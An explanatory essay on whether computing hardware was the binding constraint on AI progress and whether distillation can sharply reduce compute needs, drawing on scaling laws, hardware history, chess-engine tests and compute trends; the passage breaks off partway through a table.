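# Whether compute limited AI progress, and whether distillation can sharply reduce the compute AI needs

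## What the two claims say and what would test them

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to build or run an AI system. Two claims about it recur in arguments about AI. The first is that the supply of computing hardware set the pace of AI progress, more than ideas or data did. The second is that developers can distil large models into much smaller ones that keep their abilities, so the compute AI needs could fall sharply. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

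Both claims are less precise than they sound. An input can limit progress in several senses, and "the compute AI needs" can refer to at least four different quantities.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds the model text and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

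Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For language models, it is the cross-entropy of the next token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, the approximation that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used for their model Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running a trained model is cheaper per token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter,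 because nothing has to be adjusted. Chinchilla would have to process about 4.2 trillion tokens before running it had cost as much compute as training it. (These shortcuts ignore some of the work a model does to relate each token to the ones before it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) puts that term back in, because it matters for small models.)

### How a scaling law predicts loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, training data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and proposed this form:

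L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the dataset grows.

The formula's form has held up better than its first fitted constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla team had used 20 and its other two methods also gave about 20. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper added to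 the error. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio barely changes as compute grows, because α and β are nearly equal.

The losses below come from putting the sizes of three models from 2020 to 2022 into the refitted formula. They are illustrative, because GPT-3 came from a different developer and was trained on different text.

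| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla has a lower loss because it was trained on more text and has fewer parameters. The difference in loss looks small, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. So loss is a useful measure, but the size of a difference in loss is a poor guide to how much it matters to a user.

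The constants are still uncertain. The standard error on B in the refit is 1,293, more than half of B itself. Other formulas may also be more accurate. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a newer law's error on the most distant held-out models was about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's. But the Chinchilla approach is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), and it is good enough for the rough arithmetic here.

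### What makes a constraint binding

Economists who advise poor countries have a precise version of this idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) consider a government that cannot fix every distortion in its economy at once. They assign each distortion a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct welfare gain from relaxing it slightly, leaving aside the effects on other distortions. The most binding constraint has the largest λ, and a constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. Even a very large distortion can have a tiny λ. For example, if firms don't want to invest, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing does almost nothing for growth.

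In AI, the binding constraint is the input that would speed up progress most if it alone increased. This comparison only works if the increases are of similar size, such as a doubling of each input.

Suppose each experiment in a laboratory uses up one new idea and one month on a computing cluster. With ten ideas and four months of cluster time, the laboratory can run four experiments. It could run none without ideas, but doubling the ideas to twenty would still leave it at four experiments, while doubling the cluster time would allow eight. Compute is therefore the binding constraint, even though ideas are also necessary. With ten ideas and twelve months of cluster time, the laboratory could run ten experiments, and ideas would become the binding constraint because they would be scarcer than compute.

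Inputs can usually replace each other to some extent (economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution), so whether one of them limited progress is rarely a yes-or-no matter. For example, doubling Gopher's parameters would have cut its loss by about 0.011 according to the formula, and doubling its training tokens would have cut it by about 0.030. Either change would have doubled the training compute, so text limited Gopher more than parameters did.

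Gopher also shows why the largest contributor to past progress may not be the binding constraint. It had 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, so dividing the predicted improvement between parameters and data would attribute all of it to parameters. Training on more text would have been a better use of extra compute, but nobody had done this, partly because researchers had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger.

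It is easy to make the same mistake about whole countries. Santos and Hani (2021) report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from 2 years in 1950 to 7 in 2010. Ghana's schooling expanded greatly, but its income per head stagnated. Santos and Hani conclude that we can't judge whether a lack of skills limits growth without also looking at the factors that complement skills. Likewise, a steep rise in AI compute is weak evidence about whether compute was scarce.

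The phrase "with the others held fixed" obscures a disagreement about how much algorithms and data depend on compute. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from the research group MIT FutureTech, treats them as largely a result of compute: with more hardware, early researchers would have seen which ideas worked, and the field would have attracted more people and money. If that is right, the total effect of extra compute is larger than its direct effect. Good ideas also make people want to buy more hardware. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* similarly cautions that the shares of progress attributed to compute and efficiency are not causal, because the efficiency gains might never have come without the added compute. Anyone who says that compute "drove" progress should therefore specify whether they mean its direct or total effect.

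### Four bills for compute

"How much compute does AI need?" has a different answer depending on who is paying and for what.

| Bill | What the compute buys | Can distillation cut it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery (experiment compute) | Trial runs that find and test new methods | Not directly |
| First training | The first model with a given ability | Not obviously, as a capable teacher must already exist |
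| Reproduction | A later model with the same ability | Possibly |
| Running (inference compute) | Each use of a trained model | Yes, if the student is smaller |

The Chinchilla work used experiment compute for its 400-odd trial models and first-training compute for the final 70-billion-parameter model. In the trials that compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, about half a percent of the final run. Other developers then needed only to read the paper to learn the result, roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

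Reproducing a model's performance can cost far less than achieving it the first time. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly attributes 6× of that drop to cheaper hardware and 2.5× to better use of the chips. That leaves about 40× for better learning methods and better training text, which is the part that lowers the FLOP count. Most of these factors are guesses by a self-described non-expert.

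This fall in the compute needed to match an existing ability is called catch-up progress, and estimates of its speed vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. An earlier study, which covered 2012 to 2023 and left out everything done to a model after its main training, estimated about 3× a year. Even the highest estimate would not show how much compute the first developer to reach the next new ability will need.

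The compute needed to run a model depends on its size and how much people use it. Chinchilla uses a quarter of Gopher's FLOP per token because it has a quarter of the parameters. But if this reduction leads people to use the model ten times as much, total compute goes up.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced a method that is easily confused with distillation because of its name. They recorded the whole learning history of programs that learned many tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and trained a network to predict the next action in those histories. The network then improved at new tasks by trial and error without any change to its parameters. The method copies a learning process rather than compressing a large model into a small one, so its results are not evidence for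 or against the second claim.

### Strong and weak forms of the first claim

The strong form of the first claim is that compute was the binding constraint for nearly the whole history of AI. MIT FutureTech argues for a version of this in which the constraint was hardware efficiency, meaning the amount of computation a dollar buys, rather than willingness to spend. The weak form, which hardly anyone disputes, is that progress needed much more compute than early researchers had, and that compute was the binding constraint in some periods and for some abilities. MIT FutureTech itself says that better algorithms, more data, more efficient hardware and more money were all necessary.

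The ideal test would be to rerun history from 1990, giving researchers a thousand times as much computing power and changing nothing else. Since that is impossible, the best evidence for the strong form would be old methods that failed on the computers of their time but worked, with little change, on later ones. The best evidence against it would be newer methods that could have run on older computers.

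nanochat is evidence of the second kind, for one narrow case. If the factor of 40 is anywhere near right, the hardware of 2019 was more than enough for GPT-2's abilities, and what developers lacked was better methods and better text. It doesn't settle whether anyone could have found those without the compute of the following years.

Chinchilla also gives evidence for both sides. By the refitted formula, a developer who kept to 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, and nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute, to reach the same loss. One idea therefore had the same effect as a nearly sevenfold increase in compute (researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain), which seems to favor ideas over compute. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because it made little difference until training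 runs were huge and because finding it took many expensive runs. Both reasons suggest that the advance depended on compute. The fact that compute and ability rose together is much weaker evidence than either of these cases, because money, data and the number of researchers rose at the same time.

### Strong and weak forms of the second claim

The strong form of the second claim is that a student many times smaller than its teacher can keep practically all of the teacher's abilities, so the total compute AI needs would fall sharply. The weak form is that distillation makes it cheaper to run, and perhaps to reproduce, abilities that some large model already has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes roughly the weak view. It proposes distillation as the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has been falling by about 3× a year, but treats its role in training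 as much less certain.

The scaling law provides a specific threshold for testing the strong form. It includes a penalty for small model size that more training text cannot remove. In the refitted formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters can never reach Chinchilla's loss, even with unlimited text. That figure applies to ordinary training with 2022 methods and depends on the formula's uncertain constants. If students well below such a threshold matched their teachers, and students trained on ordinary text with equally modern methods did not, that would show that distillation can achieve something more data cannot.

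The choice of test matters at least as much. If a student model matches its teacher on the kind of question it was trained on, that shows only that it learned those answers. To support the strong form, the student would have to match its teacher on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones and ones that depend on rare facts. A gap between the two models that widens as tasks get further from the training material would count against the strong form.

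For AI as a whole, the compute used to train the teacher also counts. A company can fairly leave it out when distilling a model it has already trained for other reasons, and so can a rival that pays only for the teacher's answers. If each new ability keeps appearing first in a large model that takes a lot of compute to train, and reaches small models only later, then distillation reduces the compute needed to copy and run that ability but not the compute needed to reach it first. Supporting the strong form requires cases where developers reached a new ability with much less total compute, including the compute used to train any teachers.

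## Hardware, ideas and data before 2012

MIT FutureTech's case that compute limited AI progress rests mostly on the decades before 2012, the year when a neural network trained on graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest. It points out that many of the basic ideas of modern AI date from the 1940s to the 1960s, and argues that nobody could have made up for slow computers by buying more of them. If data and later ideas also depended on hardware, as it believes, then hardware efficiency was the binding constraint for most of the last 70 years.

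### Which ideas existed early

In a 1948 paper, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the text before it. The paper also introduced entropy as a way to judge such predictions, and the loss that language models use today derives from it. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight (a parameter), adds the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. By 1962 he was discussing "deep" networks with several layers of neurons.

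These early networks were physical machines. In the perceptron, each weight was a variable resistor turned by a motor, according to LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), and a similar device called Adaline stored its weights in electrochemical components. Making a network bigger therefore required building more parts.

A single neuron also can't do much. According to Widrow and Lehr's *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990), it can compute 14 of the 16 possible logic functions of two inputs, but it can't, for example, compute whether the two inputs agree. Networks with several layers can, but training one requires working out how much each neuron in the earlier layers contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how a slight change in each weight would change the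 error. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The neurons have to respond smoothly for this to work, because a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change the output of a neuron with a hard threshold.

MIT FutureTech counts backpropagation among the early ideas, because several people discovered versions of it before its general use began in the mid-1980s. But these versions were of little use to the field because hardly anyone knew about them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to find a way to train several layers, failed, and worked on signal processing for 20 years instead. Paul Werbos devised backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 and published it in his 1974 dissertation, which remained almost unknown. David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982. It spread only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rediscovered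 it again and explained it clearly in 1986.

The binding constraint on neural networks before 1986 was probably ideas, or at least the spread of ideas. Werbos didn't need a large computer to derive the method, and the Stanford group struggled because it lacked that method. Faster computers might still have kept more people interested in the problem in the meantime.

By 1990 backpropagation was well known, and researchers were complaining about computers. "Speed limitations keep such networks relatively small," Widrow and Lehr wrote. MIT FutureTech fairly quotes this line as contemporary evidence that hardware was the constraint, but omits the rest of the sentence, where they add that small networks had already handled some surprisingly difficult problems. Networks of fewer than 150 neurons had controlled simulated vehicles and detected undersea mines. Widrow and Lehr also warned that enormous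 processing power would do little good unless people learned to use it effectively.

MIT FutureTech's view that data depended on hardware is easier to accept. Around 1988, IBM built a translation system, Candide, from the digitized records of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough for simple word statistics. Today's text collections required the internet, cheap computers and a huge number of people writing online. But MIT FutureTech concedes in a footnote that this writing took a great deal of human labor, so hardware was necessary for the data but not sufficient.

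### What the compute would have cost

MIT FutureTech estimates what it would have cost at three dates to train a model like Claude Opus, a current model from Anthropic, to show that early researchers couldn't have overcome their hardware limits by spending more money. It assumes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and ignores the cost of data and of finding the right methods. ENIAC was the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer, Titan was the largest supercomputer of 2012, and the H100 is a recent AI chip from Nvidia.

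| Hardware | Assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP per second for 9 years; $487,000 to build; 150 kW of power | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan, 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 25% used, for 7 years; $97 million to build and upgrade; 8,200 kW | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 40% used; $1.50 an hour each | $105 million |

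ENIAC could have done about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in nine years. Building it and powering it at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about $724,000, or roughly $5 per million FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $8.6 × 10²¹ after multiplying by 16.93 for inflation. MIT FutureTech rounds this to $9 billion trillion and puts it at 70 million times the current output of the world economy. Doing that many FLOP would have taken some 700 trillion ENIACs running for nine years.

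The 10²⁶ FLOP figure is an outside estimate, and MIT FutureTech gives no source for it. Anthropic's only related statement here is in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. If the estimate is ten times too high, every cost in the table is too, but the ratios between the costs stay the same.

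The essay overstates one of those ratios by a factor of a thousand. It gives the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, but its own rounded totals give 750 billion-fold, and the unrounded totals give about 719 billion-fold. Its figure for the fall from Titan to today, 114-fold, is correct.

The slip matters because MIT FutureTech then says that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. With the corrected ratio, it grew only about 1.7 times more. This doesn't refute the argument that efficiency mattered more than spending, because the investment figure can't be right either. It assumes growth of 1.5× a year for 66 years, or about 420 billion-fold, so a project that cost one dollar in 1946 would have cost about $420 billion in 2012.

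The growth rates make more sense if they measure the training compute of each model, which rises both when hardware gets cheaper and when developers spend more. If so, the corrected numbers support MIT FutureTech. Cheaper hardware could account for the entire rise in training compute before 2012. After 2012, training compute grew about 740 million-fold at the essay's rate of 4.3× a year, and cheaper hardware explains only a factor of 114 of that growth.

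Still, the calculation proves less than MIT FutureTech wants it to, because even a trillion-fold shortfall in an input doesn't make it the binding constraint. Nobody could have trained Claude Opus in 1946, but nobody had the text or the methods then either. It is more useful to ask what researchers could do once they got somewhat better hardware, and the arrival of graphics processors is a good test of that.

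### The arrival of graphics processors

An ordinary processor (a CPU) carries out a few complicated instructions at a time. A graphics processor (a GPU), developed for video games and animation, does the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so it suits GPUs well.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much faster a graphics card could train neural networks than a CPU. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time, on an Nvidia GTX 280, a desktop graphics card. Training a 45-million-parameter model on a million examples took about 29 minutes with the card and nearly 35 hours with a dual-core CPU, a 72.6-fold speedup. For smaller models the speedup was as low as 13-fold. A four-layer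 network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Comparable published models had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, so the card allowed models more than ten times as large. But Raina and colleagues reported only speeds, so their results don't show that the larger models were better.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain networks with plain backpropagation on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Many researchers had concluded that plain deep networks were no better than shallow ones, and had moved on to more complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that deep networks just needed more training. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280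 graphics card. It misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, beating the previous record of 0.39%.

The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the CPU in the same computer, so the CPU would have needed about six months for the same training. The best kind of evidence for the strong form of the claim that compute limited AI progress would be an old method that had seemed to fail and then worked on newer hardware, and this result is very close to that. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress may matter more than progress in algorithms and software.

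They did need one newer idea, though. Using a technique from 2003, they slightly distorted the training images before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without this, a network with 12 million weights could have memorized the 60,000 digits. The extra data came from computation, which the card also sped up.

The best-known result of this period is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognize a shape wherever it appears. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. On the 2010 test images, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and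 its top five guesses were all wrong 17.0% of the time. (The conference's abstract gives 39.7% and 18.9%.) In the 2012 contest, the top five guesses from a combination of several such networks were all wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet would have taken well over a year to train on a single CPU, if the 40-fold GPU speedup that Cireşan and colleagues measured applies to it. But later methods needed only 1/44 as much compute to match its accuracy, so its own methods were far from the best possible use of two GPUs.

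### The hardware lottery

GPUs also changed which ideas looked promising. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For decades, the available hardware did not suit neural networks. A CPU fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel, so it spends much of a large matrix multiplication waiting for data. Researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. But most of the special AI computers that companies and governments then built suited logic programs, and these computers had too few customers to pay for further development. Video games eventually created a mass market for parallel chips.

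Hooker's argument is about the kind of computation a dollar buys, while MIT FutureTech's is about the amount. She mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognize cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Both kinds of chip were on sale the whole time, so the saving came from choosing the right one and working out how to program it. Cireşan and colleagues note that before 2007, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. So for a few years, people already had hardware at home that could have sped up neural networks, and software was part of what held researchers back.

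Hooker overstates how much CPUs held back neural networks when she says they made it impossible to train networks with several layers, since Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one on a workstation in 1989. The claim that big networks were nearly impossible to train on CPUs is easier to defend. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her history is better evidence that hardware influenced the direction of research than that it determined how fast research progressed.

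Ideas can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, because this creates a market for it. Influencing hardware this way would have been hard in the 1980s, when neural networks had few users, and it is still slow. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

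### Modern methods on a 1989 workstation

If hardware was the main limit on AI, modern methods should have been of little use on old computers. Andrej Karpathy tested this in 2022 by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten digits from postal codes. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the 1989 network as an early result of backpropagation, which let LeCun train networks deep enough to be useful.

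The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained with 23 passes over 7,291 small images. Training took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and lasted three days on a Sun workstation. ENIAC could have done that many operations in about four years, but it had nowhere near enough memory to hold the network. Karpathy's reproduction took about 90 seconds on his laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits, and he had to guess some details of the design. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

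He then added modern methods one at a time, keeping each as he went on to the next.

| Version | Mistakes | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| + cross-entropy loss | 87 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights | 72 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and a simpler neuron | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
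| Modern methods, 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that it can't rely too much on any one neuron. Together the modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the network larger or slower to run. Training took longer, because the final version needed 80 passes instead of 23, which would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. But Karpathy found that using extra compute for more passes with the 1989 methods barely helped. On this task, then, better ideas would have improved the results a great deal on the computer LeCun already had.

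More data helped less. Training with the 1989 methods on about seven times as many images reduced errors by a third. That run made 100 passes over 50,000 images, about 30 times as much computation as the original, and would have taken roughly three months on LeCun's workstation. Someone would also have had to label the extra images.

The experiment also provides some evidence that compute limited progress. After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements, and he concluded that going much further would take a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. He also tried a tiny transformer, the design that current language models use, and at this size it did worse than the 1989 design. Several other important inventions since then only help in much larger networks, so a researcher who had thought of them in 1989 would have had good reason to discard them.

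### Modern chess programs on 1990s computers

Chess allows a similar test, and players' strength is easy to measure. The Elo system rates players by their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850. People who stress raw computation, as Rich Sutton does in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, therefore often cite chess.

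*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, reports 10,000 games in which the modern chess program Stockfish 8 played with less and less computation. The program stayed at Kasparov's level down to about 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486 processor from 1994 could manage 70 million. So with modern software, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. On a good 1997 desktop, the same program would have reached a rating of about 3,000, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The author estimates that the advantage of modern software is equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

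In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, the author says that the tests used a gigabyte of memory, which almost nobody had on a 486. That probably matters little, because extra memory seems to gain Stockfish only a few Elo points. More importantly, the advantage shrinks on the even slower machines of the 386 era, where no program can search very far. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, also needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo points on old hardware. That figure excludes the compute for training its network, which developers first had to do on modern machines.

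*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse test, with an older program on a faster computer. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute (five doublings) to match the 2021 version. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop processor rose about eightfold (three doublings). The paper attributes 50% to 70% of the progress, measured in Elo points, to software. The games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split might differ in slower games.

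### Did the better methods need later hardware?

One objection to both tests is that they give old computers the results of later research. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find those methods first, and trying out 100 versions of LeCun's network one after another would have taken 300 days on his workstation, compared with two and a half hours on Karpathy's laptop. Chess programmers have the same problem, because most improvements to a strong program are small, and it takes about 10,000 games or more to tell reliably whether a change is worth 5 Elo points. The Stockfish team finds its improvements by playing new versions against old ones, which a programmer with one 486 could have done only on a tiny scale.

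This objection is strong for methods that people find by trial and error, so later hardware may have contributed to much of the chess result. It is weaker for the biggest single improvement in Karpathy's list, shifting the training images by a pixel, because the idea is simple and testing it would have taken about eight days in 1989. It is weakest for backpropagation, which several people derived on paper.

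Dropout doesn't require a fast computer, but better hardware gave Hinton's group a reason to look for it. The group introduced it in 2012 while using GPUs to train large networks, for which overfitting (memorizing the training examples instead of learning general patterns) was a serious problem.

### Whether labelled data was missing

A rival explanation for why neural networks succeeded in 2012 and not earlier is that researchers had lacked labelled examples. AlexNet's photographs came from ImageNet, a very large collection with human labels that Fei-Fei Li started in 2006, according to VentureBeat. LeCun has made a similar point about his early work. *The Oral History of AI*, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's account of an interview with him, reports that data was expensive at the time and nobody could collect it quickly from the internet. LeCun stopped working on neural networks from 1996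 to 2002.

Missing data can't fully explain why AI progress was slow in the 1980s and 1990s. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, millions of times more than LeCun's 1989 network, and would have taken tens of thousands of years on LeCun's workstation. Even if he had had all of ImageNet in 1989, he could have used only a tiny part of it.

The explanation fits the last few years before 2012 much better. By 2009, Raina and colleagues could train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, on one desktop graphics card. The comparison is rough, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image and so needs more computation than its size suggests. But it means hardware of about the right kind was available three years before AlexNet. Raina and colleagues didn't have a million labelled photographs to train on, or dropout to keep such a large network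 from memorizing them.

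## Compute and ability since 2012

AlexNet trained for less than a week on two desktop graphics cards. Thirteen years later, Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about a billion times as much training compute. Neural networks became vastly more capable in between. But training compute grew partly because developers became willing to spend far more on hardware and learned how to use many chips at once, so the gains in ability don't prove that a shortage of chips had been holding AI back.

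### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", drew attention to this growth. OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems by counting their operations, or from the number of chips and the training time. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained by having it play Go against itself, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That meant training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. Between 1959 and 2012, the compute behind headline results had doubled only about every two years.

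But AlphaGo Zero was unusual in using most of its compute to simulate games, so Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, leaves it out of its trend. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4× a year since 2010. For the largest language models, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5× a year since 2020. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth from AlexNet to Grok 4 also works out at about 5× a year.

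Most of this growth came from spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5× a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has risen about 1.49× a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but this split is rough because the figures cover different periods. The Bank of Canada's *Measuring the AI Economy* suggests a similar split for all AI compute in the United States, where spending grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025 and raw capacity by over 200%.

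The extra money mainly bought more chips per training run and more time on them. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

So cheaper hardware could account for the whole rise in training compute before 2012, but not afterward. In 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost only millions of dollars, according to OpenAI, while the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. A developer who wanted ten times as many chips could probably have bought them, but few were confident that the results would justify the price, and using the chips together was difficult. From 2014 to 2016, splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns, until new training methods and faster connections between chips made it possible to use more of them effectively.

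For much of the 2010s, then, hardware supply probably wasn't what held developers back, though more compute might still have improved their models more than any other change.

### The case for compute

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for the importance of compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that AI researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use more computation, especially search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his view, general methods work better in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper.

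Sutton's essay is more about which methods work best in the long run than about which input is scarce at a given time. A researcher who accepts its lesson still has to find a general method that works, and convolutional networks and backpropagation took a long time to find and spread. The essay supports the claim that compute limited AI progress only if such methods are easy to find once there is enough compute to run them.

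Scaling laws provide better evidence because they come from experiments that vary compute and keep the method the same. If Chinchilla's developers had used ten times as much compute and kept to 20 tokens per parameter, the loss would have fallen from 1.974 to 1.921, according to the refitted formula. Another tenfold increase would have brought it to 1.886. Each step removes about a third of the remaining gap between the model and an ideal predictor. The gains shrink, but developers can estimate them before paying for a run, whereas they can rarely estimate the gains from a search for new ideas in advance.

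### What 809 language models show

Scaling laws don't show how much of the progress that actually happened came from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. Their regression has this form:

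ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for a score of about 73%. Releases are divided into three periods, and all models released in the same period share the same period effect, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantages, or "secret sauce". The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

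The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing another effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The period effect for the latest models is 0.692, and 0.692 / 0.789 is 0.877, so shared progress since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.877, or 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half remains unexplained. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of each period's best models to compute. The table gives their breakdown of two changes over time, in log-odds.

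| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
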